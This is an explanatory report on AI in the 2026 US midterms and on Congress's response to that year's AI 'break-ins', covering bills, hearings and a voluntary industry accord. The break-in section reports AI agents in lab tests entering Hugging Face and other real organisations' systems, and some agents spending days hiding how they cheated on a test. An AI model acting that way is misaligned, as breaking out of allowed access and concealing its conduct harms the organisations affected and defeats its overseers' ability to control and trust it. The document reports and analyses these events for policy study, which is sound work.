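Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3 (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for*; Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). They gained at least seven Senate seats and more than 40 in the House. In notable general election races, most of the candidates that the two AI networks backed won or lost with their parties.

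| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One won | Three lost |
| Public First | Four won | One won, four lost |

This table, based on the races Gage lists, leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats. The group's largest general election loss was in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". Wiener won Pelosi's old House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support.

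The split between AI donors did not closely follow party lines. In one Florida House race, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, while Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. If candidates' positions on AI had mattered more than party that year, the Republicans Public First backed should have done better than those Leading the Future backed. The few cases only slightly suggest that they did.

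Every candidate whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost. Gage counts this as 11 victories out of 11, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten defeated candidates. Nine were Republicans in a very bad year for their party, and the tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The swing against Republicans does not explain his defeat, but one race is too little evidence to credit the advertisements.

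### Data centers on the ballot

Local votes on data centers show voters' views more clearly, because voters faced the question directly. The side that wanted to limit or stop development won 40 of 41 measures, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). In those 40, voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. A wider count in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) found that the restrictive side won 46 of 47 votes, with a median share of about 77 percent.

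A margin that large is hard to reach without voters from both parties. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. But residents were voting on a building nearby, and they had reasons to object that apply to any large industrial plant. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76 percent when the ballot named data centers and 64 percent when it did not, though the measures also differed in other ways.

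Democrats tried to benefit from this opposition. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) cites an analysis that found they aired advertisements against tech companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

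It is less clear that the message won votes. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Campaigns may have used the theme more in difficult races, which would produce this pattern even if the ads worked. Reason suggests another explanation, that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats had little to set them apart on the issue. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had become more skeptical of data centers before he lost to a Democrat.

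### Why one poll found 56 percent and another 1 percent

According to Gage, 56 percent of respondents in an NBC exit poll rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major influence on how they voted. When Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people after the election what had driven their votes, AI came last, at 1 percent.

The form of the question can explain most of this difference. The exit poll let voters call several issues a major factor, whereas Cygnal's figure describes what mattered most. If 56 of 100 voters cared a lot about data centers, but all but one of those 56 cared even more about prices or healthcare, the first kind of question would give 56 percent and the second 1 percent. NBC's own October poll supports this explanation. When it asked for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3 percent named AI data centers, according to Reason.

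The exit poll may also have asked about a different subject. Reason describes its question as being about AI data centers, which many voters connect with their electricity bills. A voter could call data centers a major factor without having thought about whether AI might escape human control. Lundry argues that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of the problem voters could see.

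Neither percentage measures how many people changed their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data center in their community chose Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but those who did still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) likewise concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

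Democrats may nevertheless be gaining issue ownership of data centers. The environmental group Climate Power says an exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Their lead on AI in an October poll was 7 points. Climate Power has an interest in promoting the larger number, and voters in a Democratic wave may have favored the party on almost any issue.

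### Whether AI will become an ordinary party issue

The economist Arnold Kling expects AI to become part of the existing conflict between the parties. Kling thinks only college-educated Democrats care intensely about the subject, and that they will add opposition to AI to the causes they already share. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, largely agrees about voters but argues that donors, campaign staff and policy experts have split in a new way. Some labor Democrats and populist Republicans now oppose the same companies, while wealthy donors disagree with others in their own party.

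The early state laws support the view that AI is being absorbed into existing partisan disputes. Legislators divided over AI when it became tied to racial bias or business regulation, and by 2026 it was also tied to energy prices and the environment. The election may have widened the partisan gap in Congress without changing anyone's mind, because the Democrats backed by Public First won while most of the Republicans it backed lost. New members who were helped by supporters of AI rules will therefore mostly be Democrats.

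Factions on AI may last because some of the interests behind them cut across the parties. Republican governors want to keep their states' powers, rural Republicans object to data centers, and both super PAC networks plan to stay active for the 2028 elections. Neither network benefits if AI becomes one party's issue. Donors can sustain these factions among politicians even if few voters choose candidates by their position on AI.

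Saunders proposes ways to test these ideas. Kling predicts that Democrats will boo anyone who praises AI at their 2028 convention. The political scientist Andy Hall expects a wider backlash if unemployment rises by about two points and people blame AI. Saunders says the right's growing revolt against data centers could also split voters along new lines. If either happens and voters still do not sort themselves by their views on AI within an election cycle or two, Saunders would accept that the new division existed only among donors.

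The local measures suggest that the revolt against data centers has grown, but Republicans' votes in November fit absorption better. The November election was an incomplete test, since many voters had no candidate who favored data centers to vote against. Factions among politicians may matter sooner. Hashim expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but they would still need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster on an AI bill.

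## Washington's response to the AI break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also entered real organizations' systems during tests.

The break-ins were the first real test of how American parties respond to an AI incident. Most voters in both parties already favored stricter rules. Companies were at fault rather than public officials, so neither party could simply blame the other, the way many people blamed the opposing party after Hurricane Katrina. Democrats and Republicans both started by questioning OpenAI, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

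### Bills and inquiries from July to mid-September

The first proposal came within weeks, on July 23, when House members announced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It appears to be the bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

Congress paid much more attention in September, only partly because of the break-ins. OpenAI had published its own investigation in late August. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic because the companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Other employees also publicly warned that AI could kill everyone.

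Two days later, senators from each party wrote to OpenAI separately. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and sent 16 questions with a deadline of October 1. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, according to Solender and Curi's *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (2026). He also complained that the company had removed important details from its public report. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and was strengthening its security, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

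On September 12 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for more government oversight. President Donald Trump found this suspicious. On September 14 he posted that AI destroying humanity was a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In another post that day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

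House Speaker Mike Johnson made a calmer case for leaving the companies alone. He thought the warnings were overstated. He said companies "can self-police" and were free to slow down, but a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). He also signaled the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

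Not all Republican senators followed the president. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax". Majority Leader John Thune said that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race, according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to pass his "kill switch" bill. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely soon after it.

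### The Senate negotiations

Thune was negotiating the most promising bill with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that they disagreed about how far it should go.

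The senators had not published a text, but Senate aides described the draft to Reuters. It would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic harm. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

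The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The senators may also have had different dangers in mind. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, and a law limited to those might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not take up a bill before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

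### A blocked bill, an accord and a hearing

On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board by unanimous consent, which needs no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Warner called his request simple and "as pared down as possible", but Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes Cruz as saying that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

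The same day, Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of leading technology companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Under the document, each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology, though "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

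Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI" the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to testify. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that some had spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on it. "These are our warning shots," said Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senators in both parties heard the same account of the break-in, but the new evidence came after the talks had stalled and the House had left.

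### What each bill would do

| Bill | Main provisions | Who would hold the most power |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan (Republican, Democrat) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; federal law overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Commerce Department |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (Republican, Democrat) | A federal program tests advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Energy Department |
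| Lieu–Moran (Democrat, Republican) | Powerful models must have a "kill switch" | Department of Homeland Security, which could order shutdowns |
| Kennedy (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut down their systems | The companies themselves |
| AI Safety Board (Democrats) | Enforceable standards, early access to models and incident reports | A new board in the Commerce Department |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft (two Republicans, one Democrat) | Duty of care; federal law overrides state laws | Federal officials, with appeals to the courts |
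| Sanders–Casar (independent, Democrat) | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until safety rules exist | A federal regulator |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the broadest of the House bills. It would require developers to address in their public frameworks whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety publicly, rather than leave that to the security agencies. Some AI safety advocates and Democrats opposed the bill because it would override state laws, but the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI.

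Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a vote on their testing bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that the bill would make sure the testing continued. Trump and Johnson opposed new federal restrictions in general, so their objections also applied to the Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills. Neither bill reached a vote in the full House or Senate.

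The term "kill switch" referred to two policies. Lieu and Moran wanted the government to be able to order a shutdown, while Kennedy wanted companies to control the switch. A legislator who feared rogue AI could support both, but one who also feared giving officials power over private companies would support only Kennedy's.

Warner's AI Safety Board would have had more power than the National Transportation Safety Board, which can only recommend changes. The bill would have required frontier AI developers to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, but only 72 hours if it imminently threatened national security. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

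### What changed after September

After the accord, Trump stopped dismissing the danger of AI, but by November 19 he had not endorsed any of the bills in Congress. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

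The administration was also taking closer control of the government's AI work. In June, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. It set a voluntary review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)). The resulting framework was still secret in October, when Democrats demanded answers about it (Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026)). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, an independent division, to report informally to a White House office. This could make a compromise harder, because several of the bills rely on the Commerce Department and most Democratic voters already distrust the government to regulate AI.

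By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the seven proposals. No federal statute specifically required AI developers to test frontier models before release, publish safety plans or report incidents like the break-ins. The June order's request for early access and the September accord were both voluntary.

State governments went further. California's law on safety plans and incident reports was already in force when the break-ins happened, and New York's was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois in July became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

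The break-in also led to lawsuits. On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". California sued on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Courts can award damages or order a company to stop a practice without 60 Senate votes, but they have to apply laws that legislators wrote with human wrongdoers in mind. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Tech Policy Press that existing laws might apply to the incident, but warned of "a lot of confusing case law" without a clearer statute.

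### The case against federal rules

The best argument for waiting holds even if the danger is real. Researchers do not yet know how to make AI agents reliably safe. Hobbhahn, who favors stronger safeguards, told senators that some models already reason in ways people cannot fully understand and that nobody has a reliable technical solution for monitoring them. A law written in a few weeks might therefore lock in tests that soon become useless. The filibuster would then make the mistake hard to correct, because it can also block bills that fix bad laws.

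Foreign competition makes such a mistake more harmful, because Chinese developers would not have to follow American rules. Tillis proposed that the industry work out its own standards and that Congress then turn some of them into law. The September accord allows for the same sequence. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways, though it leaves questions unanswered. Companies that cause damage may already be liable under state negligence and product-liability law.

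This argument is stronger against detailed technical standards or a pause than against tests and incident reports. A company can report a break-in within 30 days without a scientific breakthrough or much delay to its research. Reports would also give Congress some of the knowledge that opponents say it lacks. At the hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents had occurred because companies might never disclose some of them.

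Johnson's argument was weakest where it equated regulation with a moratorium. Of the seven proposals, only the one by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have paused AI development generally. Voluntary audits also may not resolve the conflict between safety and profit when companies regulate themselves. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. The July break-in happened during a test that a company was running under its own controls.

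### What stood in the way

Party leaders were the most clearly divided. The president and the speaker, both Republicans, opposed new rules, while many leading Democrats called for them. Other politicians were less divided along party lines. Hawley, a Republican, wanted mandatory tests of new models before release and planned a bill to make AI companies liable for damage. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke at the same AI conference on September 15.

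The parties disagreed over preempting state AI laws, both with each other and internally. Cruz said that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding those laws if the federal standard was too weak. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws after Republican Marsha Blackburn backed out of a compromise with Cruz (Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

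Overriding state laws also changes the calculation in Krehbiel's model of how senators vote. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness, having no AI law rates 0, California's law 40 and a proposed federal standard 30. A senator who wants strict rules could see the federal bill as an improvement if their state has no AI law, but as a step backward if they represent California, where it would loosen the rules.

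Competition with China worried members of both parties. At Hawley's hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Nobody at the hearing could show how long a particular safety rule would delay American companies.

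The industry's influence is harder to judge because companies wanted different things. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in mid-September OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks. It may not have wanted stricter rules overall, since the draft would also have freed companies from state laws. The accord let companies promise safety without penalties and gave Republican leaders something to cite in place of a bill. When Johnson left the White House on September 29, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation. This does not prove that companies talked leaders out of acting, because Trump and Johnson had opposed new rules before the lunch.

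There was little time before the election, but leaders had some choice about how to use it. Cruz canceled a committee meeting on AI legislation that he had scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In mid-September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities. The Senate had passed the 2022 gun act within a month of the Uvalde shooting, also in an election year, but the president wanted a bill then and 21 people had just died.

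### Party division or disagreement over the remedy

Party division can explain only part of what happened in Congress in the autumn of 2026. It explains why the House took no vote and why a Republican objected to Warner's bill, which Democrats backed. It does not explain why four of the seven proposals had sponsors from both parties, why Democrats disagreed about Trahan's bill, or why Cruz and Klobuchar kept negotiating after Trump had called the danger a hoax.

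A second interpretation is that the parties agreed on the danger but not on what to do about it. Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety. The seven proposals differed mainly over who should have power over AI companies. But Trump and Johnson, who had the most power to stop a bill, had publicly disputed how serious the danger was.

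The second reading fits the Senate negotiators better, and the first fits the leaders who decided whether a bill could advance. The two problems probably made each other worse. Cruz had less reason to compromise on testing while the House refused to take up any AI bill and the president might veto one. If the negotiators had agreed on a text in September, Johnson would have had to defend blocking a specific bill that the Senate majority leader had helped write.

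Washington's response may not count as legislative gridlock, which requires a majority in favor of changing the law. No bill appeared to have enough support to pass, according to Roll Call. Neither chamber held a recorded vote on one. The filibuster may have shaped the talks, since Republicans needed Democratic votes, but it never defeated an AI safety bill. Without a recorded vote, nobody can say where the pivotal senator stood or whether that senator would have supported a bill if the parties had been closer together.

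The break-ins may also have been too mild to force a decision. They caused no known deaths, and most people could not see any damage. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said. Schatz thought the Senate should return to Washington before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", which suggests that even supporters of a law did not consider the July break-in catastrophic.

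### Plans for the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and will decide which AI bills reach a vote. Before the election, Lieu privately proposed creating a bipartisan AI committee if Democrats won the House. In October, Cantwell published a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). As the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as its chair.

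Democrats will still need Republican votes. With 56 Senate seats, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto, which also requires two-thirds of the House. Trump's position therefore affects the size of the coalition they need more than the election result does.

Republicans are likely to ask for limits on state laws in return for their votes. Both the Obernolte–Trahan bill and the Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft included that exchange, and Cantwell has not ruled it out if the federal standard is strong enough. But as more states adopt strict laws, Democrats will demand more before they agree to override them.
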